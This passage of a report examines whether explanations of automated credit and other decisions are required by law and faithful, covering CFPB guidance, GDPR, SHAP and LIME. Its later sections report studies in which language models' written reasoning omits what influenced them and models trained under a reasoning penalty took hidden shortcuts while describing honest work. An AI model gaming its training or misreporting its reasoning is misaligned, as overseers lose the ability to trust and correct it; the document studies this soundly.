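The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. JD Supra noted at the time that buying the model from another company was no excuse. Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In Circular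 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on this checklist when its reasons did not accurately or specifically describe why they had refused someone. For example, if a model marked an applicant down for her profession, the lender could not tell her that her income was too low.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the nearly 70 documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The CFPB (2025) gave the general reason that agencies should impose binding requirements through regulations and individual cases, not guidance. It did not withdraw Regulation B, and the circulars had only interpreted duties already in that regulation, so a lender that sends a false reason still breaks the same rule as in 2024.

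A lender probably faces less risk of federal enforcement now, however. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reported that the CFPB was also cutting enforcement back to what statutes require, and according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, it has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State regulators and private plaintiffs can still act, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns lenders that other regulators and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. The American legal duty to explain is therefore unchanged, but lenders have less official help in applying it to complex models, and federal enforcement is weaker.

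### The same refusal in three letters

Suppose that a bank in Ohio and a bank in Vienna both refuse the woman who earns 30,000 a year, now in dollars or euros, using the same model. The American notice could be very short:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are that your income is insufficient for the amount of credit you requested, and that your debts are too high in relation to your income.

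The bank would add a standard paragraph describing the ban on discrimination in lending and naming the agency that enforces it. If the bank had used a credit bureau's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would require it to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

In Vienna, if the model made the decision alone, she could ask for the logic under the GDPR. A reply along these lines would probably be enough:

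> Our automated system refused your loan application. It used your yearly income of €30,000, your monthly debt payments of €700 and your record of repaying past loans to estimate how likely you are to repay this one. We lend to applicants who score at least 200, and you scored 150. Your income lowered your score the most. If you had earned €45,000 and everything else were the same, we would have offered you the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your view and contest the result.

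If a loan officer had considered the case properly, and if Article 86 already binds the bank, the letter would concentrate on how the officer and the system worked together:

> A loan officer refused your application. Before deciding, she read a score from an AI system that estimates how likely applicants are to repay. Your score was below the level at which we normally lend. She could have approved the loan anyway, but decided against it because your income was low for the amount you requested and your existing debts were high.

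The GDPR letter gives her the most information. She can check the figures, see how far she was from approval and demand a review. The American notice lists what counted against her but not by how much, so she cannot tell whether a small pay rise would have changed the decision. It also gives her no right to have a person at the bank look again. Its advantage is that the bank must contact her, whereas in Vienna she has to know that she can ask for an explanation. Only the Article 86 letter has to state how much the officer relied on the machine, which she would need to know before arguing that the officer had simply followed it. But Article 86 does not itself entitle her to a new decision.

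None of these letters would satisfy Vredenburgh, because none gives the bank's reasons for setting the cut-off at 200 or for thinking income is a fair test. Each letter would also look the same if the bank had got its reasons wrong. CK suspected this kind of mistake in her own score. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to an explanation more than five years after she first won in Austria.

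## The case against requiring explanations

A letter that gives a refused loan applicant false reasons can look exactly like one that gives true reasons, so critics of explanation requirements would rather protect applicants by testing outcomes. For example, a test could check how many of the people a bank's model scored as good risks repaid their loans. These critics think the bank can rely on a model that does well on such tests even if nobody can say how it works, and that no explanation makes a model acceptable if it does badly.

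### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Buijsman sums up London's analogy in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023): randomised trials are the best basis for choosing a treatment, so hospitals should also choose algorithms by how well they perform.

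London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory sounded sensible, but clinical trials showed that it was false.

He thinks hospitals should need more than a good accuracy figure before trusting a system. Regulators would limit each system to the tasks it had passed tests on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and then compare it with existing care in a trial, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

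London applies the same reasoning to a case that supporters of interpretable models often cite. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the scores to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a purpose nobody had tested. That is true, but someone has to notice that the purpose has changed. Comparing predicted and recorded deaths would not have revealed the problem, whereas anyone reading a simple model could have seen that it treated asthma as protective.

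Buijsman objects that explaining how a drug works is different from explaining the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms. London could answer that she can defend following a well-tested algorithm similarly, by saying it has usually been right about patients like this one. The strength of that defence depends on how closely the patient resembles the patients it was tested on.

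Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) called explainability in health care a false hope because current explanation methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation as a more direct route to safe systems. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even an approximate explanation can help doctors use a system more accurately and justify their decisions.

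### What the Swedish screening trial tested

Transpara, a neural network that looks for signs of breast cancer in mammograms, has been through the kind of trial London wants. In a Swedish trial separate from the one mentioned earlier, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with Transpara or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

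The trial mainly tested how many cancers screening would miss. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 82 cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds with AI and 93 without. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance. AI narrowly met the researchers' target of being no more than 20% worse, since the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer missed cancers to 18% more. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues also found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

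The radiologists in the trial saw more than a verdict, so the trial does not prove that doctors can do without explanations. The software, Transpara, gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, about 30% of examinations, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists looked at these images first without the marks and then with them. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the alarm was obviously false.

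The researchers wanted all this to influence the radiologists. Imaging Technology News (2025) quotes them as hoping for a "beneficial bias", in which low scores would reduce false alarms, while high scores and marks would make radiologists less likely to overlook a tumour.

The marks are a limited explanation because they show a radiologist where to look but not what made the area suspicious. She also cannot trace how the network arrived at its score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of the same product, reports that the manufacturer does not disclose the detailed training data. A rule that allowed only systems whose reasoning people could follow would have excluded Transpara, and radiologists would probably have found some of these cancers later. This is good evidence for London's position.

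However, the trial did not compare AI with explanations to AI without them. The AI group combined the risk scores, the marks, the new division of labour and the callback instruction, so the results don't show how much the marks contributed. The trial also did not test AI working alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

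### Which decisions need reasons

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to demand explanations from AI as such, because the need for an explanation depends on whether a decision could harm someone, not on who or what makes it. Robbins expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly starts dancing. The need for an explanation in the first case doesn't mean that children in general must be explainable.

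A principle that covered all AI would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. If a bank's software blocks a card because a payment looks fraudulent, the customer can confirm the payment, and all that matters is how often the software is right. Robbins also cites a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it cannot cause harm, since an operator without it would also have missed the cases it misses. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might assume nothing is wrong unless the software raises an alarm. The recruiters who put in less effort when they had a better system suggest that this could happen.

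This objection is stronger against the broad ethical principles Robbins quotes from companies and campaign groups than against most of the law. American law requires notices only for credit decisions, and Article 86 covers only listed high-risk uses that seriously affect someone.

Robbins is stricter than the law on loans. He thinks an applicant who is refused deserves reasons, and concludes that banks should make the decision using rules that a programmer has written out, not machine learning. He calls the problem with explainable machine learning a catch-22, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, but a bank that knows this could write those considerations into ordinary software and would not need machine learning.

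Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and admission test scores, and still need a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students. Buijsman points out that people can recognise a cat, or tell whether a driver acted sensibly, without being able to write down the rules they use.

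These replies seem right, and they apply to the bank too. Its staff may agree that income, debts and payment history are fair considerations, but need data on past borrowers to learn how they combine. A loan officer could still reject a refusal based on the applicant's height. But she couldn't tell from an acceptable list of reasons whether the model had weighed them well. The bank would have to look at results to find that out.

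Robbins also thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system. An applicant may learn that her debts were high for her income, but she probably doesn't know what level would justify a refusal. Robbins accepts that she may need the information for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

### Reaching the same goals by other means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people who want explanations usually want to know that they can rely on a system, or that it doesn't discriminate. She argues that requiring interpretability mistakes "one possible solution" for the problem, and so discourages people from looking for other solutions.

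*Against Interpretability* (2021) questions whether describing a model's inner workings would give anyone a reason for its output. In Pedeferri's summary, the paper compares such a description to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

Krishnan appeals to reliabilism to show that a system deserves trust. On this philosophical view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. She would address discrimination by examining the training data and comparing results between groups. She also considers how a doctor should weigh a model's opinion alongside their own. She argues that it would help to test which features the model responds to, which doesn't require following its calculations. If the doctor and the model reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is strong evidence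 when they relied on different signs and weaker evidence when they relied on the same ones.

Her approach works best for detecting discrimination. Robbins describes software that recognises cancerous moles better than dermatologists overall but performs poorly on dark skin. Dark skin is not among the software's reasons for calling a mole harmless, so an accurate list of those reasons could look acceptable. Comparing its error rates across skin tones would reveal the problem. Buijsman accepts that such tests might detect most discrimination, but doubts that they will catch every case in practice.

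If a doctor and a model look at the same signs and reach opposite conclusions, a list of the signs doesn't settle who is right. Buijsman notes that two doctors would ask each other why. Krishnan thinks explanations may still be needed for scientific discovery, or because the public will not accept opaque systems in some roles. She says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

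### The charge of a double standard

Perhaps nobody meets the standard that explanation requirements set. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose accounts of their decisions are often rationalisations. A loan officer may sincerely say she refused an applicant because of his debts when she was really put off by his accent.

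The same is true of people whose judgement others respect. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that scientists who sort data into categories may be influenced by irrelevant features without knowing it, yet other scientists can have good grounds to trust their work. Babic and colleagues draw a comparison with an appeals court, which would review only the trial judge's written reasons even if the judge were a former prosecutor who leans towards the police. London makes a similar point about doctors who adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, often by drawing on associations they could not fully describe.

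Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people. They discuss automated transport in particular. One reason to agree with them is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she sees, while a flaw in a bank's model affects everyone who applies. People are also familiar with human mistakes and can plan for them, but few would have predicted that a car would mistake the moon for a traffic light.

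Scale is also an argument against requiring explanations. A bank can run its model on a hundred thousand old applications in an afternoon and count the mistakes, which it could never do with a loan officer. If algorithms are easier to test than people, it may be reasonable to ask for more testing and less explanation.

The charge does show that an exact account of inner causes is too much to ask, since no official provides one. But people still ask officials for reasons, partly because a stated reason commits the official to something others can check. If a loan officer says that an income of £30,000 is too low and approves a similar applicant with £28,000 the next day, she has to explain the difference. A bank's letter can commit the bank in the same way, even if nobody can verify what happened inside the model.

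### Disclosed reasons and gaming

Explanations could also make a model less accurate, because people could use them to game it. Suppose the bank's model gives a higher score to people who have closed their unused credit cards, because careful people tend to do that. If the bank's letters mention this, careless people will close their cards too. They will be no more likely to repay, so the score will predict repayment less accurately, and applicants who didn't know to close their cards will look riskier by comparison. The danger is greater in fraud detection, where a thief could use a precise explanation to avoid being blocked again.

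How much this matters depends on what the model uses. An applicant who pays off her debts to improve her score also becomes a safer borrower, and Vredenburgh's causal explanations would mostly encourage changes of this kind. If the bank checks payslips, knowing the income threshold does little to help an applicant lie about her salary. The factors easiest to exploit tend to be only loosely connected with repayment, and an honest applicant has good reason to object to them.

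American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s without making credit scores useless. This is only weak evidence that explanations don't lead to gaming, because lenders' notices list factors without saying how much each one counted. A letter that states how much more income would have changed the decision reveals more, and someone who collected thousands of such letters could work out much of the model. Auditors and regulators can see the full details without this risk. The threat of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold some details from the public, especially in fraud investigations, but not from auditors and regulators.

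### Where outcome testing falls short

Breast screening suits outcome testing unusually well because a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and two years of follow-up reveal many of those that screening missed. But someone still has to choose which outcome matters. The Swedish trial measured how many cancers screening found, not how many women died, and the extra cancers found can include some that would never have caused harm.

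The bank's task is harder because it learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. The woman it refused has no chance to repay, so the bank cannot tell from its records whether refusing her was a mistake. It could test its model's rejections by lending to a random sample of the people rejected, but it would have to accept the losses.

An employer can't see how the people it turns away would have performed, and it may not agree with its own managers about what a good employee is. It could test a model against managers' ratings, but then a model that copied their prejudices would score well. In benefits cases, the right answer is usually a matter of law. Nothing a claimant does later reveals whether she was disabled enough to qualify when she applied, so the agency can only compare the model's decision with another official's. Houston's school district had no independent measure of good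 teaching to check its teacher scores against. In disputes like these, people first have to argue about what the right result is, and to do that they need to know the rule and the reasons for it.

Testing the whole model is also little help in judging a single decision. If a bank refuses 10,000 people and 95% of the refusals are correct, it has still wrongly refused 500, and the accuracy rate doesn't help any of them show that their refusal was wrong. Buijsman suggests that Krishnan would answer with software that detects unusual cases. Such software can warn that an applicant is unlike the people in the training data, but it can't determine whether the model still assessed her application sensibly. The bank could have an employee review disputed refusals, but the employee would need to know something about how the model reached them. Buijsman has since argued that accuracy alone is not enough.

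A model's performance can also fall when conditions change. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure they will work in new settings. The Swedish trial used one make of X-ray machine, and a single unit read all the images. A hospital with different equipment can't assume it would get the same results.

London argues that hospitals should keep monitoring their systems, but the results can take years. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the final figures on missed cancers appeared in January 2026. By 2023 the researchers in Germany were using a slightly newer version of Transpara, and had to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the algorithm was the same. A bank may also wait years to learn which of its new borrowers will default. An explanation could reveal a problem earlier, for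 instance by showing that a model had started responding to a hospital's new scanner instead of to signs of cancer, but only if the explanation accurately described what the model was doing.

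## Whether generated explanations describe what the model did

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced a model's output. It is hard to measure for a black box because nobody has a true account of how the model produced its output to compare the explanation with. But researchers can examine how each method generates explanations and check whether an explanation stays the same after changes that should not affect it.

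### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It applies this rule to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the model's inputs.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and monthly debt payments, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The woman who earns £30,000 pays £700 a month towards her debts and scores 30. A typical applicant earns £45,000, pays £300 a month and scores 70. SHAP splits the 40-point gap into a part due to her income and a part due to her debt payments.

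SHAP divides the 40-point gap between her score and the typical applicant's by scoring hypothetical applicants. Someone with her income and the typical applicant's debts would score 60, and someone with the typical income and her debts would score 55. Changing the typical applicant's income to hers lowers the score by 10 points (from 70 to 60). If the debts have already been changed, the same step lowers it by 25 points (from 55 to 30), because a low income reduces the score more for someone who also owes a lot. SHAP takes the average, so income's share is −17.5. The two figures for debt are −15 and −30, so its share is −22.5. The shares add up to the 40 missing points, and debt is the main reason for the refusal.

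With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could switch to the applicant's values. In symbols, the share φᵢ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison people. The second bracket is the change in score when input i joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum covers every possible S. With two inputs, each proportion is one half, which gives the simple averages above.

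Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that divide a score in this additive way, only this one has a particular set of desirable properties, such as shares that add up to the whole gap. But the bank's model never subtracted 17.5 points for income. The applicant would have lost 10 points for her income even with typical debts. The other 7.5 are half of a 15-point penalty for having a low income and high debts together, which the method splits equally by convention.

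Another problem is that some of the imaginary people could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that changing someone's credit limit but not the percentage of it they have used can create a record that no applicant could have. They avoid this by switching such linked inputs together, but they don't check whether the other combinations are plausible. A model's scores for impossible applicants are weak evidence of how it treats real ones, yet those scores affect the shares.

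### Two main reasons for one refusal

SHAP gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen the comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that this choice should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. A refused applicant probably wants to know why the bank approved other people and not her. Comparing her with typical applicants may not tell her that, and it can count a factor in her favour merely because hers is better than usual.

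Suppose the bank instead compares her with a typical *approved* applicant, who earns £60,000, pays £350 a month and scores 80. The same model now gives these results:

| | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with a typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison person's score | 70 | 80 |
| Her income, their debts | 60 | 55 |
| Their income, her debts | 55 | 70 |
| Her own score | 30 | 30 |
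| Share for income | −17.5 | −32.5 |
| Share for debt | −22.5 | −17.5 |

Income is now the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Both calculations are correct, so a letter telling her that her income lowered her score the most would be true under only one of the two comparisons.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payment was the main reason for the refusal. The main reason became credit use when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed despite similar late payments, because those people were using only 27% of their available credit on average.

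American law doesn't settle which comparison a lender should use. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official commentary on Regulation B describes comparisons with people who barely passed and with all applicants, so a lender could probably defend either. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed using this kind of calculation to choose the reasons in an adverse action notice. In the two-input example, the comparison would hardly affect the notice, which would list both income and debts. It matters more when a model has dozens of inputs and the notice has room for four, because a factor that drops from third place to sixth is left off.

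### LIME and counterfactual search

LIME explains a score without using a comparison person. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula resembles the EDPS's house-price example. It might add about 2 points for each extra £1,000 the applicant earns and subtract about 7 for each extra £100 she pays towards her debts each month.

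These numbers describe a formula that imitates the model near one applicant. If the model's scores jump in that region, perhaps because it treats everyone earning over £32,000 differently, a straight line will fit them badly and the explanation will be wrong. A user can measure the fit before relying on the explanation.

LIME also measures something different from SHAP. It estimates how the score responds to changes in the applicant's file, whereas SHAP divides the gap between her score and somebody else's among the input features. Debt could explain most of that gap even if a small pay rise would improve her score more than a small debt repayment. The two methods can therefore rank debt and income differently without either being wrong.

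A counterfactual search looks for an application close to hers that the model would approve. The table contains two. She would have scored 55 with the typical applicant's income of £45,000 and her own debts, and 60 with her own income and the typical applicant's payments of £300 a month. Both scores are above the cut-off of 50, so the bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, or that lower debts would have.

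The software usually looks for the closest alternative, but someone has to decide whether £15,000 more a year is a bigger change than £400 less a month. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application. If the Vienna court accepts one in CK's case, as the Court of Justice suggested it might, she will get a statement that is easy to verify, but the agency will have chosen it over other true statements.

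### How often the methods disagree

*XALIGN* (October 2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German loan data. The methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. But they sometimes disagreed on how much a given value mattered, or whether it counted for or against the applicant. *XALIGN* treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is not a quirk of one technique, but not as proof that the model has learned a real cause.

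*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the factors in a credit-risk model overall. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but ordered them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 is an identical order, though with only eight factors that could be chance. Owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A notice listing the top ten factors would have been much the same under either method, but the main reason would have differed if the notice gave only one.

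Agreement can also be misleading. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations for 27 models that predicted wine quality about equally well. For almost every wine, LIME ranked the same factor highest for all 27 models, although the models were of two types. SHAP's explanations varied more from model to model. The models may have relied on the same factor, since the dataset was simple, but LIME's linear formulas may also have hidden differences between them. The paper also tested whether explanations for pairs of models reflected how each model responded when an input changed. About 14% of the testable pairs failed, and SHAP did no better than LIME.

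Companies have known about these disagreements for years but have not found a good way to resolve them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had seen explanations disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

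### Whether the same method gives the same answer twice

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting numerical inputs such as age into bands, a routine step in preparing data. The sorting left the models' accuracy unchanged. It changed the shares SHAP assigned to each factor by up to 59 times as much as the method's own random variation, but the three most important factors stayed the same. This is reassuring for American notices, which list reasons without saying how much each one counted, but less so for explanations that tell an applicant, for example, that her age mattered twice as much as her occupation.

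Rankings are much less reliable when inputs are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one puts every input in order, without ties. They checked the proof by computer. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, tend to move together, so a model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either. Suppose a bank trains the model twice from different random starting points, and one version relies mainly on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that puts either input first must change between versions or be wrong about one of them, and the only way to avoid this is to rank the two inputs as tied.

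They also found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They measured the importance of inputs across a whole model, so the figure doesn't show how often one applicant's main reason would change. The retrained models really did work differently, so the figure also isn't evidence that SHAP described any of them wrongly. An applicant might still feel she had learned little if the reason in her letter depended on a random number.

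Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP results of at least 25 retrained models, which cuts reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable inputs as tied. But if only one of 25 models refused the applicant, the average mostly describes the 24 that did not. It would then be a weak answer to a court that asks for the procedure "actually applied", unless the bank also used all 25 models to make the decision.

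*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can have different SHAP explanations even when they make the same predictions. Testing a model's predictions therefore would not reveal which explanation fits it.

For an applicant, the most serious instability is that SHAP can give different reasons when it is run twice on the same model and the same person. The number of combinations SHAP has to consider doubles with every extra input, and with 50 inputs there are more than 500 trillion for each input. The general-purpose versions therefore estimate each input's share of the prediction from a sample of combinations and a sample of comparison people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran such estimates several times on the same model and the same people. In one example from the German loan data, the model rated the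 applicant a bad risk with high confidence. The first run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. The second gave none of these, and instead listed savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

How often the explanation changes between runs depends heavily on the data and the model. On a large credit dataset, two runs for the same person disagreed about the leading factor 42.9% of the time with one kind of neural network. Choosing the people used for comparison more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. With the same kind of network on two small datasets, one of them the German loan data, the usual leading factor came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the order changes easily when several factors have nearly equal shares. Explanations could change between runs even when the model was confident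 in its prediction.

The study used 100 comparison people, a common choice, and cites earlier work that found steadier results with 1,000. Using more people takes more computing time, and explaining 9,000 applicants once had already taken about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. But that is only about ten seconds per person, so a bank explaining one refusal could repeat the calculation to check whether the main reason stays the same.

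Replacing the comparison people with a few representative summaries also gives steady results, and does so more quickly. In 78% to 90% of comparisons on the large credit dataset, however, the resulting top three factors differed markedly from those based on everyone. As in the example with two comparison people, the steadier method measured something somewhat different.

### Explanations in a dispute

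Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a party with an interest in the result can shape post-hoc explanations to suit itself without the other side noticing. If they are right, a court should treat a bank's computed explanation as the bank's own account of its conduct, not as independent evidence of why the model rejected an applicant.

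They think a refused applicant who suspects discrimination would be better served by direct tests of the model's decisions. An examiner with little access to the model can only check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with enough access to check more has little need for the explanation. They don't raise this objection when everyone involved has the same goal, such as when a bank's developers look for faults in their own model.

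This seems right about discrimination, but even a self-serving explanation commits the bank to a claim others can check, as a loan officer's stated reasons do. The bank may have picked the counterfactual that suited it best, but it can't safely give a false one.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before answering, but nothing guarantees that the reasons in the text are the ones that determined the answer. The model produces this text the same way it produces any other, by predicting what should come next. A benefits agency that used one to assess claims would get a page of reasons with every decision, but couldn't assume that the decision was based on them.

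*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. According to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the rate at which the reasoning did so was often below 20% and sometimes only about 1%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument about the question that didn't mention the hint.

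The same paper reports that Young (2026) later tested 12 models that anyone can download and found them faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show that written reasoning became more faithful after 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion of the answer the user seemed to want.

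Hints are a narrow test, because a model might fail to mention a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists other tests, in which researchers stop a model before it reasons, insert a mistake into its reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, and then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

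*Position* (2026) uses a further test that would suit loan and benefit decisions well. The tester changes the factor that the written reasoning treats as decisive and runs the case again. If a model rejects a claim because the claimant has too much in savings, it should decide differently once the savings are gone. An agency or a supervisor could run this test without looking inside the model. But the test can only confirm that savings mattered, and the claimant's nationality might have mattered too. *Lie to Me* cites research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model's reasoning can seem faithful in tests and still leave out factors that an overseer needs to know about.

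Training can make such omissions more common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without making the answers less accurate. Dragan and Popa of Google describe another case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

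The model didn't become more honest in its work either. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. These findings come from one small training run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Google cites the episode to help explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

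*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reported a similar result in models trained to stay close to their original behaviour. These models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

A legal duty to give acceptable reasons could create the same pressure. If a lender trained a model to write reasons its compliance staff approved of, the objectionable reasons might disappear from the text but still affect the decisions. No one has reported this happening at a lender, but the Google run shows how it could happen without anyone intending it.

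Written reasoning is still useful for catching a model misbehaving. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at revealing cheating than looking only at its actions and outputs, even when the reader is a weaker model. Incriminating reasoning therefore deserves attention, though its absence is little evidence that the model behaved well. But a refused applicant needs assurance that the reasons she was given were the real ones and the only ones.

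### What researchers can check inside a model

Researchers can also compare the generated text with what happens inside the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* summarises several recent results of this kind. Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) found that models settle on answers before they generate any reasoning. Another 2026 study altered individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's preference for its answer shifted. Only steps in about the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning made a difference. Tutek and colleagues (2025) tried to erase the content of a single step from the model itself to see whether the answer depended on it.

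The most detailed of these studies distinguishes two ways a model can reach an answer, reasoning and recall. Recall dominated in "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. These models usually retrieved an answer first and then wrote a plausible argument for it.

With access to a model's internals, an investigator can sometimes expose a false explanation by showing that a passage of reasoning had no effect on the answer, or that the answer came before the reasoning. This access requires cooperation from whoever built the model, so a bank that rents one from a technology company may be unable to provide it. Showing that an explanation left nothing out is much harder, because the investigator has to think of each factor that might be missing before testing for it.

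## Whether simpler models remove the problem, and what they cost in accuracy

A bank that can't be sure its generated explanations are faithful could use a model that doesn't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She treats an explanation of a black box as a second model that imitates the first, and argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, the bank wouldn't need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten.

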